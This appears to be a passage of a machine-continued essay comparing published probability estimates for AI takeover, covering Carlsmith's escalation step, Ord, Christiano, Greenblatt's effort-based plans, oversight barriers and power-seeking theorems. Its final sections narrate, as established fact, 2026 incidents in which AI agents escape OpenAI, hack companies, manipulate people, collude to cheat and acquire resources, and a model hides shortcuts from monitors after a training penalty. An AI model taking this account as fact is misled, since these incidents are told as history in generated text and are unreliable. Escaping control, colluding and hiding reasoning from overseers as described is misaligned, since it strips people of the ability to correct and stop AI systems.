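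The experts' overall probability of catastrophe by 2050 should lie between 1 and 5 percent. Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also counts as a serious disaster, which kills at least 50 people. Dividing the catastrophe range by the 62 percent probability of a serious AI disaster by 2050 therefore suggests that, if such a disaster happens by then, the chance of a catastrophe by the same date is between 1.6 and 8 percent. This calculation treats the two medians as if they were one person's answers.

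Good Judgment's 5 percent estimate for escalation falls within this range, but the agreement means little. Most events that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion would be far smaller than step 4, and the experts mainly expected them to come from errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, with no AI seeking power. That would make the range too low as a guide to escalation. On the other hand, some AI catastrophes would come from people misusing AI, and those don't belong in step 5. The endpoint also leaves out any takeover without mass death.

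Panel members disagreed about correction much as Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner did. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave governments less time to adapt. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the round closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The ban didn't meet the panel's criterion because the models had already been released, but it shows that a government can restrict a powerful system before any trillion-dollar disaster.

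In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The Institute's experts gave AI only a 1 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress. "Catastrophic" is a broad term, and the two groups can't have had the same sort of event in mind.

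### Starting conditions and endpoints

In the table, "none" means that respondents did not have to assume any earlier event. Figures are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Group | Starting condition | Endpoint | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 2022 | No catastrophe before APS systems | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | 25% (combined estimate) |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | AGI by 2070 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None | 38% (combined estimate) |
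| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | None | Extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task | "Extremely bad" outcome | None | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Tournament, 2022 | None | AI cuts population below 5,000 | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
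| Tournament participants, later survey | AGI by 2070 | Human extinction | 2200 | Superforecasters 3%, experts 7% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | None | Extinction or million-year collapse caused by AI | 2100 | Skeptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | None | AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Skeptics 1%, concerned 32% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | None | Extinction, halved population or very low well-being because of AI | 1,000 years | Skeptics 30%, concerned 40% |
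| Experts, McCaslin and colleagues | None | AI cuts population below 5,000 | 2100 | 17% (average) |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Slow 2%, rapid 10% |
| *Good Judgment's superforecasters, for comparison* | Steps 1 to 4 | Disempowerment | 2070 | 5% |

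## Other researchers' stage-by-stage estimates

Surveys mostly collect totals, but several researchers besides Carlsmith and his reviewers have published the stages behind their estimates. They divided the problem in different places, and none of the four breakdowns below includes a trillion-dollar disaster as a stage, so anyone who wants a figure comparable with step 5 has to work it out from the stages each author used.

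### Ord's two stages

Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe Carlsmith adopted, used two stages in *The Precipice* (2020). He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a one in two chance that someone in the coming century will develop AI agents that outperform people at almost every task. He put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in that period at about one in ten. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if such agents are developed.

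Ord's 20 percent covers everything between the agents' arrival and the catastrophe: whether people build them with the wrong goals, whether they seek power, and whether anybody stops them. Carlsmith's figures for the same stretch multiply to about 8 percent. Even if he had considered escalation certain, the result would have been only 19.8 percent (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.95). Ord must therefore have thought one of the other stages more likely than Carlsmith did, or counted catastrophes that Carlsmith's chain leaves out. Some of the gap comes from the starting point, since an APS system may be mediocre at most things, while Ord's agents are not.

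According to the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord does not seem to define "unaligned AI" precisely, so it is unclear which catastrophes his one-in-ten estimate includes. He may also imply more precision than the evidence allows. The true risk could be far lower than one in ten, but it could not be a hundred times higher.

In the book, Ord argued that a skeptic who says one in a hundred is not so far from his own one in ten, because it doesn't take much evidence to move a person from one figure to the other. Moving from odds of 1:9 to 1:99 takes evidence eleven times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. He added that either figure would make AI a global priority. This is a good defense of working on the problem, but it does little to support the 20 percent estimate.

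Ord later told Robert Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that AI research done by AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He still took the possibility of an explosion seriously enough to support a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States and China. An explosion would leave people less time to correct a misaligned system, so his doubts are a reason for a lower second-stage estimate.

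### Takeover, death and other losses

In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for AI takeover and mass death. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post, shows them as diagrams.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones and a takeover follows | 7% |
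| **Any AI takeover** | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason connected with AI, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% |
| **Future irreversibly ruined within ten years of powerful AI** | 46% |

Christiano's 46 percent is the sum of the 22, the 9 and the second 15, so takeover makes up slightly less than half of the total. The second 15 covers permanent dystopias, unwise commitments and people "driving ourselves crazy". By powerful AI he meant AI good enough to make human labor obsolete. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33, 50 or 66 percent on different days.

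The 7 percent estimate covers a case that Carlsmith's chain barely addresses, in which the first generation of systems behaves acceptably but the successors they design do not. By then people might depend on AI to notice problems, which would make correction harder than in Carlsmith's scenario.

By Christiano's figures, at least half of AI takeovers would kill most people. He thought people's survival would depend mainly on whether the systems cared about them a little, perhaps because of ordinary morality or because the systems' values were complicated and messy. By contrast, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 12 percent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of the catastrophe risk he estimates.

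Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, questions an earlier link in the argument. He observes that most of the discussion has been aimed at showing that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, which alone doesn't establish that humans would lose theirs. Belfield had raised a similar question about step 5.

#### If the problem is hard

Christiano's table doesn't give the chance of takeover once misaligned systems exist, but his replies to readers come close to doing so. He thought it quite unclear how hard the alignment problem would be, and he did not know whether systems would learn to deceive their trainers, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones, or how much useful intellectual work AI would do before it could take over. He said that anyone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his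 takeover figures.

Doubling 22 percent gives 44 percent, which is roughly Christiano's estimate of disempowerment given that alignment is hard. This is his closest equivalent to the combined step, which Carlsmith puts at 26 percent. The comparison is loose because Christiano's figure allows for the chance that powerful AI never arrives and has no 2070 deadline.

Christiano also estimated that if nobody made any effort to prevent a takeover, the chance that systems built by people take over would rise from 15 percent to about 50 percent. If the neglect continued indefinitely, the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80 or 90 percent. One reader, who thought disaster was the default, gave at least 95 percent on the assumption that whatever governments and companies tried proved ineffective. That assumption nearly guarantees a high estimate, since ineffective measures are by definition ones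 that didn't prevent the takeover. Christiano conceded a similar weakness in his own version, because it is hard to say what "no effort" means when companies want products that work and would fix some of the problem anyway.

In September 2026 Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). This is more pessimistic than his long-held expectation that AI would develop gradually and be made safe, but it can't be converted into new figures for his stages.

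#### A total with no stages

Christiano was responding to a warning by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, also responded. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered existing models a low risk but worried about future systems that could improve themselves, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* (2026).

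Hubinger's estimate doesn't include a separate figure for escalation. Like the survey totals, it only sets a minimum for that figure. If he expects the deaths to come from misaligned systems, he must think such systems have more than a 10 percent chance of disempowering people.

### How hard the world tries

Christiano's figure for a world that makes no effort suggests that the answer depends heavily on what people do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, builds his whole estimate around this. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, describes five levels of effort:

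- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C:** The leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then quickly hands further work over to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way.
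- **Plan D:** Companies show little interest, and a small team inside each one does what it can with limited computing power.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, about 45 percent under Plan D and 75 percent under Plan E. The plans differ mainly in how much time people have between the first dangerous systems and the point when they must trust AI to carry on the work, with each plan leaving less time than the one before. He concluded that most effort should go into improving outcomes in worlds like C and D, where the people inside AI companies matter a lot.

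These are conditional estimates, but the condition is effort, not the deployment of a misaligned system. More effort could lower the risk by making misaligned systems rarer or by making them easier to stop, and the totals can't show which. With invented figures, both of these readings fit:

| | Misaligned systems deployed | Takeover, if deployed | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First reading:* Plan D | 60% | 75% | 45% |
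| *First reading:* Plan A | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| *Second reading:* Plan D | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| *Second reading:* Plan A | 35% | 20% | 7% |

In the first reading, ten years of cooperation prevent misaligned deployment but hardly change what happens if it occurs. In the second, cooperation more than halves the chance that a misaligned system wins. Someone who accepts the first reading should give nearly the same answer to step 5 whatever governments do.

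Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. By the summer of 2026 he estimated the risk under it at about 19 percent, or roughly half that if countries carried out the plan almost perfectly. By then he had also changed his definitions to match *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario he and others published that July.

Their scenario bears on whether anyone could stop a misaligned system after trouble began. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of it, describes an agreement under which about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centers that governments can declare and inspect. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new machines, or countries could build the machines on neutral ground, where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. Verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the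 cost of a new data center. Carlsmith doubted that anyone would know which building to hit, or dare to hit it. An agreement like this is designed to settle both questions in advance.

The main objection is that the agreement has to exist first. One critic, who runs an advocacy organization, complained that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed when people can change it. The same critic suspected that the gap between an ordinary Plan A and a near-perfect one is mostly a matter of political will. If so, the 19 percent estimate is already based on governments being only half-committed.

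### Four barriers

Ord, Christiano and Greenblatt all ask how things go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how things could go right, and then work out the chance that every way fails. This is the model that Grossi's commentary criticized for treating the layers too simply. It has four barriers:

1. *Technical plateau.* Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
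2. *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. *Alignment.* Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
4. *Oversight.* Some of them do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Write *T*, *C*, *A* and *O* for the failure of each barrier in turn. Then

P(humanity is destroyed) = P(*T*) × P(*C* | *T*) × P(*A* | *T*, *C*) × P(*O* | *T*, *C*, *A*)

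The three philosophers illustrate the formula with several imaginary forecasters. One, the "alignment fan", thinks that the barriers have chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent of holding, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Starting with 1,000 possible futures, the calculation goes like this:

| Barrier | Chance that it holds | Futures it saves | Futures still in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
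| Technical plateau | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 180 | 720 |
| Alignment | 50% | 360 | 360 |
| Oversight | 40% | 144 | 216 |

The alignment fan's risk is therefore 21.6 percent. But the figure that matters for misaligned AI that already exists is in the last row, where oversight fails in 60 percent of the futures that reach it. Here is how the same two figures compare for all five imaginary forecasters:

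| Forecaster | Extremely powerful AI arrives | It is misaligned, if it arrives | Oversight fails, if it is misaligned | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 72% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 66.5% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's total is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine at each barrier. (The paper says that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, which is a slip, since 99.99 percent is only about three times the pessimist's 34.)

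None of the five is a forecast. Cappelen and colleagues claim only that the risk is at least 5 percent and that the strong optimist is too confident. They consider someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, that person must also think that alignment or oversight would work at least three times in four. People could dispute whether that belief is overconfident. Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated a 94 percent chance that AI arriving by 2070 would not ruin humanity's future through a loss of control before 2200.

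#### Why oversight might fail

Three of their reasons for doubting the last barrier concern the long run. Every safety technique depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a shutdown switch or a lie detector for AI. Small risks add up, so oversight that must last for thousands of years has to be nearly perfect. And even if AI helps to make AI safer, safety will sometimes lag behind ability, creating periods of danger. They also suspect that developers with a perfectly safe system would go on to build a more powerful one, undermining their own success.

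This applies Lifland's argument about a recurring danger to a much longer period. Oversight has the alignment fan's 40 percent chance of lasting 2,000 years only if its yearly risk of failure averages about one in 2,200.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's long time horizon raises their figures compared with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070, but their definition of destruction lowers them. It includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom, which Carlsmith would probably call disempowerment. Kate Vredenburgh, one of several philosophers who responded, pointed out that it also omits a future in which people survive but are permanently badly off. The three replied that AI systems competing for resources would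 have little reason to stop at leaving people poor, since the same motive would lead them to take the rest.

They also place correction earlier than Carlsmith does. In their model, an accident helps mainly by causing a ban before AI becomes extremely powerful. Small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to cause a ban, while large ones are likely to cause a ban but unlikely to happen. The AI must also have clearly caused the accident, and a small adjustment must not have been enough to prevent it. Their encouraging example is the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the use of airships. Their discouraging one is air pollution, which kills about seven million people a year without any general ban. Their oversight barrier matters only after accidents have failed to produce a ban, whereas at Carlsmith's step 5 people can still learn from the largest accident.

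Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety measure that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans anything, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They want people to prepare to turn an accident into a ban, which they call "accident leveraging", though they don't propose causing or allowing accidents. In another response, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred thought mass unemployment from rapid automation might serve as the warning. Cappelen and colleagues doubted it, since the Luddites only delayed the machines, and workers protesting in America would have little influence on policy in China.

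#### Conflict without destruction

Rory Svarc objected to the step from conflict to catastrophe, arguing that states have conflicting goals and seek power yet seldom obliterate one another, partly from fear of retaliation and partly because they may care somewhat about foreigners. If AI systems were similar, some misaligned, power-seeking systems would never try to wipe out humanity. Cappelen and colleagues replied that deterrence works only between opponents of comparable strength, and people might not be a match for superintelligent AI. They added that even states may well cause an extinction over thousands of years.

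They then split the question into three parts: how likely the AI is to seek power and its own survival, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. The second part, which is unusual, reflects their view that a system people constantly shut down, replace and exploit would have more reason to fight. They gave no numbers for the three parts and said only that the worry should lower the chance that alignment works by a few percentage points.

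#### A missing barrier

Leonard Dung objected that multiplying the chances of each barrier failing gives the right total only if the list of barriers is complete, and he thought it was not. For example, there might be many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned, each unable to take over because the others would stop it. People would then survive without having overseen any of the systems. Other people have kept any single human from taking over the world in much the same way. Adding a barrier called "anything else" wouldn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

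Cappelen and colleagues accepted a balance among AI systems as a possible fifth barrier. If it prevented disaster in a quarter of the cases that got past oversight, the alignment fan's 21.6 percent would fall to 16.2 percent, but they were less sure how much it would help. In a simple model with an invented 30 percent chance that each system is aligned, a single dominant system gives humanity a 30 percent chance of getting all the resources. Many systems that bargain with one another would give it about 30 percent of the resources for certain, which most people would prefer. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might easily kill people even with aligned ones present, and the aligned ones might be weaker because safety measures hold them back. Carlsmith made similar points to Aschenbrenner about rivals.

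Dung argued more generally that listing ways to survive will overestimate the risk, because the list will be incomplete, and that listing ways to be destroyed, as Carlsmith did, will underestimate it for the same reason. He therefore proposed using the first method for an upper bound and the second for a lower one. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle, but thought their list covered most of what could plausibly save humanity. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party from the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party, since few friends stay away for a reason nobody would have thought of. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no such experience of civilizations surviving superhuman AI.

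The two bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them, and Dung suggested comparing the bounds to test those probabilities. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's six probabilities and the strong optimist's four would get a lower bound of 5 percent and an upper bound of 0.01 percent, so at least one set would have to be wrong.

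## How Carlsmith and his reviewers have revised their figures

Carlsmith's 40 percent dates from April 2021. He has since at least doubled his estimate of the whole risk, and has said that escalation is one of the steps that worry him more than before. But he has never published a new figure for that step, and his best-known reviewers don't seem to have either. Most of what they have said since concerns when dangerous systems will arrive or what governments should do about them, and they could change their minds about either without changing their answer to step 5.

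### Carlsmith since 2021

At the Harvard talk in March 2022, Carlsmith showed his original figures and then said he had raised them, "especially for premises two through five". His total was now above 10 percent, but he hadn't worked out new figures for each premise. Asked how sure he was, he said he swung "pretty wildly", sometimes to a total of 40 percent or more and sometimes quite low. A year earlier he had said he swung between 1 and 10 percent. In May 2022 he added a note to the report repeating the total of more than 10 percent.

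Timing alone can't explain the increase. If Carlsmith had become certain that APS systems would arrive by 2070 and changed nothing else, his total would have risen from 5.1 to only 7.9 percent. His estimates for some of the later steps must have changed too, but nobody but Carlsmith can tell how much of the increase comes from escalation. The table compares his 2021 figures with three invented sets that each give a total of about 10 percent. All three keep his 65 percent for step 1 and 95 percent for step 6.

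| | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Combined step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carlsmith, April 2021* | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5.1% |
| All four steps raised in proportion | 95% | 47% | 77% | 47% | 36% | 10.0% |
| Mostly the earlier steps raised | 90% | 58% | 75% | 42% | 32% | 10.2% |
| Mostly step 5 raised | 82% | 42% | 67% | 71% | 48% | 10.1% |

His remarks to the audience therefore fit almost any figure for escalation from just over 40 percent to the 70s. The only specific reason he has mentioned for raising his figure is one he considered in his exchange with Soares, that a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to full disempowerment than he had assumed.

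In October 2023 the superforecasters' results made Carlsmith somewhat more skeptical of his own view, but he likened himself to the subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who still disagreed with the superforecasters there after arguing with them. He compared the forecasters' 1 percent with his original 5 percent and did not mention the higher estimate he had since announced, so it is unclear which number he was adjusting.

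A shorter version of the report came out in 2025 as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection that Thorstad co-edited. Carlsmith's conclusion, which he quoted when he announced the chapter, again gives a risk above 10 percent, but of a slightly different event, that he lives to see humanity "permanently and involuntarily disempowered". This estimate covers only disempowerment, and within his lifetime rather than by 2070. Thorstad was already citing the chapter as forthcoming in November 2024, so the estimate is older than its publication date suggests.

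In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith discussed a world in which many parties hold power and people have had some success in shaping an AI system's values. He said that before trying to take over, the system would weigh what it stood to gain, how likely it was to succeed, and how good its position would be if it didn't try. He called this "a much more complicated calculus" than a single dominant system would face. This suggests that giving AI systems something to lose could make escalation less likely, an approach his 2021 report hardly explores. By step 5 some systems have already decided that the risk is worth taking, but others may not have.

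#### The move to Anthropic

In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He gave a "double-digit" chance that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's future. That estimate could mean anything from 10 to 99 percent, has no deadline, and doesn't divide the risk into steps.

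Carlsmith gave more specific reasons for becoming more pessimistic. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and it depended on either luck or AI systems solving the problem. Luck would mean that keeping such systems under control didn't require rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, AI systems that people had little experience with would have to make those advances quickly, under commercial and political pressure, while people found it increasingly hard to check their work. They would also be working in a field that "does not allow for empirical iteration on safety-critical failures".

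That phrase is relevant to step 5 because much of the 2021 argument for recovery was that people react to failures and learn from them. If nobody survives the failures that matter most, a disaster that people survive may teach them little about preventing the next one. But Carlsmith was writing about superintelligence, and APS systems include much weaker ones, so the remark doesn't contradict the 60 percent chance he once gave to recovery.

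Carlsmith acknowledged that the culture and pay at an AI company could distort his views. He also said that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, and that he did not think Anthropic or anybody else had an adequate plan.

#### Whether countries would stop

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote after joining Anthropic, Carlsmith examined whether people could slow AI down if safety required it, a question close to whether they could correct misaligned AI. He was comparatively hopeful about regulation within one country, though still "fairly pessimistic" in absolute terms, and he thought political will might change dramatically once AI started to transform the world. AI research also depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control.

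Algorithms are harder to police than chips. If countries agreed to limit computing power but could not check one another's research, each would expect the others to keep improving their algorithms in secret and would do the same. That would limit how long the agreement could last. He compared this to the treaty banning biological weapons, which lacked effective verification and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge weapons program.

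The essay includes a simple model of a race between two countries, whose probabilities a reader could mistake for revised estimates. In the model, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, your country does better to rush too, because the risk is lower if it wins and it would rather win. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 points to the risk of extinction, so your country may well do better to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

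These numbers only illustrate the logic, but the same logic applies to step 5. After a disaster, two governments might both stop without being forced to, if both believed in the danger and each expected the other to stop. Carlsmith pointed out that some governments may not believe in it. A trillion dollars of damage would presumably persuade more of them. He concluded that even limited or temporary restraint could help, and that lasting success "remains, at least, a live possibility". This is close to his 2021 view that an adequate response was possible but far from certain.

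### What the reviewers have said since

Aschenbrenner's expectations about timing seem to have changed a great deal. In 2021 he gave APS systems a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2070. In 2024, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he proposed that once the United States was clearly going to "decisively win", it should offer to leave China and other adversaries alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted rules on safety and nonproliferation. That proposal would be of little use to someone who expected the technology to be generations away.

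The proposal also partly conflicts with his reasons for putting escalation at 20 percent. His main reason was that rivals keep one another in check, and a country that wins decisively has no rivals to check its AI systems. But a winner could enforce controls on chips, which he had also relied on. The change in timing therefore doesn't settle whether his figure should have risen or fallen.

From the start, Kokotajlo expected APS systems early, with a median date of 2030. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group he belongs to, published the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 that Greenblatt also worked on. The proposal would slow research, make companies disclose more and spread power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare". His co-author Thomas Larsen wanted the final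 stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Kokotajlo's 95 percent for escalation applies to a world where AI advances quickly. A delay could also lower the risk by making systems safer before anyone deploys them, without changing the probability of step 5. Kokotajlo told Axios that the group recommended what would be good even though its audience was "probably not going to listen", so he doesn't sound much more hopeful about institutions than he was in 2021.

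Soares has kept to his position. Bensinger, Soares and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Problem*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They also thought a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert extinction. This is consistent with Soares's 95 percent chance of catastrophe, which assumes that misaligned systems are already deployed, because the policy is meant to stop anyone from building them.

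Neither Eli Lifland nor Neel Nanda seems to have published a new figure for this step. Lifland's estimate of 80 percent is more recent than most, since Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022.

#### Thorstad's new reason

Thorstad has published no new probabilities, but he has a new argument. In 2021 his objection to step 5 was that the systems' hold on power would probably not be permanent. In his 2024 working paper on power-seeking theorems, Thorstad asked why they would want so much power in the first place. He distinguished three claims:

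- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many agents will therefore pursue some power.
- Many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, they will permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last of these would support the argument for catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he would get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them.

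This is a better argument for a low figure at step 5 than the one about permanence. Some systems might want enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage without wanting total power, and then the damage would level off. But Carlsmith's doubts about lasting compromises apply here too, since a system may need more power just to keep what it has. No one knows how common Thorstad's limited systems would be among those that had already caused a disaster, but a half-percent chance of escalation requires nearly all of those systems to be limited or to lose.

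His papers also challenge the mathematics behind the idea of power-seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues modeled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward, and treated shutdown as a state it can never leave. They then considered every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. At least as many shuffles favor the move that keeps more options open as favor the alternative, so in that sense "most" agents avoid shutdown.

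In his 2026 paper, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent can move around inside it but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would choose to go there and stay. If the theorem describes real systems, their designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a real system would instead recognize the trick and avoid Dreamland, then counting its options doesn't predict what it will do. This is a good objection, but it concerns whether systems would seek power at all, which step 5 takes as given.

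Thorstad also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. He took this as a sign that capable systems won't do whatever it takes to achieve a badly stated goal. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right thing to do in conversation and then act differently when it has a task to finish.

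### The warning shots of 2026

Carlsmith expected misaligned power-seeking to appear first in systems that people could still control, and in 2026 it did. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the year's incidents. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Over the summer, more than one such group formed, was wiped out, and was replaced by another. OpenAI made its first, partial disclosure at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the incidents had been much worse than OpenAI had disclosed.

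On the whole, these events support Carlsmith's picture of gradual progress over the fear that no warning will come, because they happened long before any system could take over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. Soares could answer that his narrow band concerns trillion-dollar disasters, and that these incidents were far smaller.

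Some details point the other way. In 2021 Aschenbrenner doubted that many systems could keep up a deception together, and here groups of agents did cooperate without their operators' approval. These agents belonged to the same company, though, and he was thinking mainly of systems built by rival powers. New groups also kept forming, which fits Lifland's worry about a recurring danger. These observations cover systems in a few companies over a few months, so they should move an estimate of escalation by a few percentage points at most.

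The incidents also matter for timing. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic found in March that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state, and hacking is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power. If agents like these count as APS systems, his first step came true in 2026, though he had given it only a 20 percent chance by 2030. That would raise the total risk by removing the doubt about step 1. It would affect step 5 only by leaving less time to prepare.

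#### From hacking to taking over

Ajeya Cotra, who once worked with Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, investigated the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face and described how a similar attack could grow. As people hand more work to AI agents, a rogue group of them could come to control an AI company's operations and the development of its later systems. By then governments and armies might depend completely on those systems, so the group could seize power by force.

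In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) quotes her account and doubts it. He agrees that agents that escape their test environments and hack companies deserve serious concern, but he thinks taking military power is much harder than people in AI safety suppose. He would rather they focus on the nearer dangers of poorly controlled AI, especially in weapons, partly because the same remedies would help against a takeover. The two disagree about how a system would get from some power to all of it, the part of step 5 that Belfield found missing from Carlsmith's report in 2021. The incidents don't settle the question, because none of the agents got far enough to try.

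#### The first reactions

In 2022, Carlsmith's best guess was that people would know about the problem and carry on. Official attitudes have shifted since then, not always in the same direction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. He thought this was partly a backlash against sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024. By July, Axios was describing the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that after Coxon's resignation in September, the chance of human extinction became a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people.

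A warning shot should draw this kind of attention, and the incidents have had some effect. In *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum writer noted a flurry of interest from companies and officials in changing how developers build AI. The writer was more optimistic than a year earlier because the risks now seemed likely to emerge gradually. They still gave only a 30 percent chance that this would be enough, because they expected developers would be unable to find and stop a rogue superintelligence in time. The remaining 70 percent roughly corresponds to step 5, though it assumes a superintelligence and no trillion-dollar disaster beforehand.

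The swing from January to September is some reason to expect a strong reaction to a far larger disaster, but also to doubt that the reaction would last. Worry about AI was high in 2023 and had faded by the time the agents got loose.

### Penalties that hide the evidence

One of Carlsmith's reasons for discounting warning shots was that developers who penalize a system for lying may only teach it which lies they can detect. Google described a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October 2026. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

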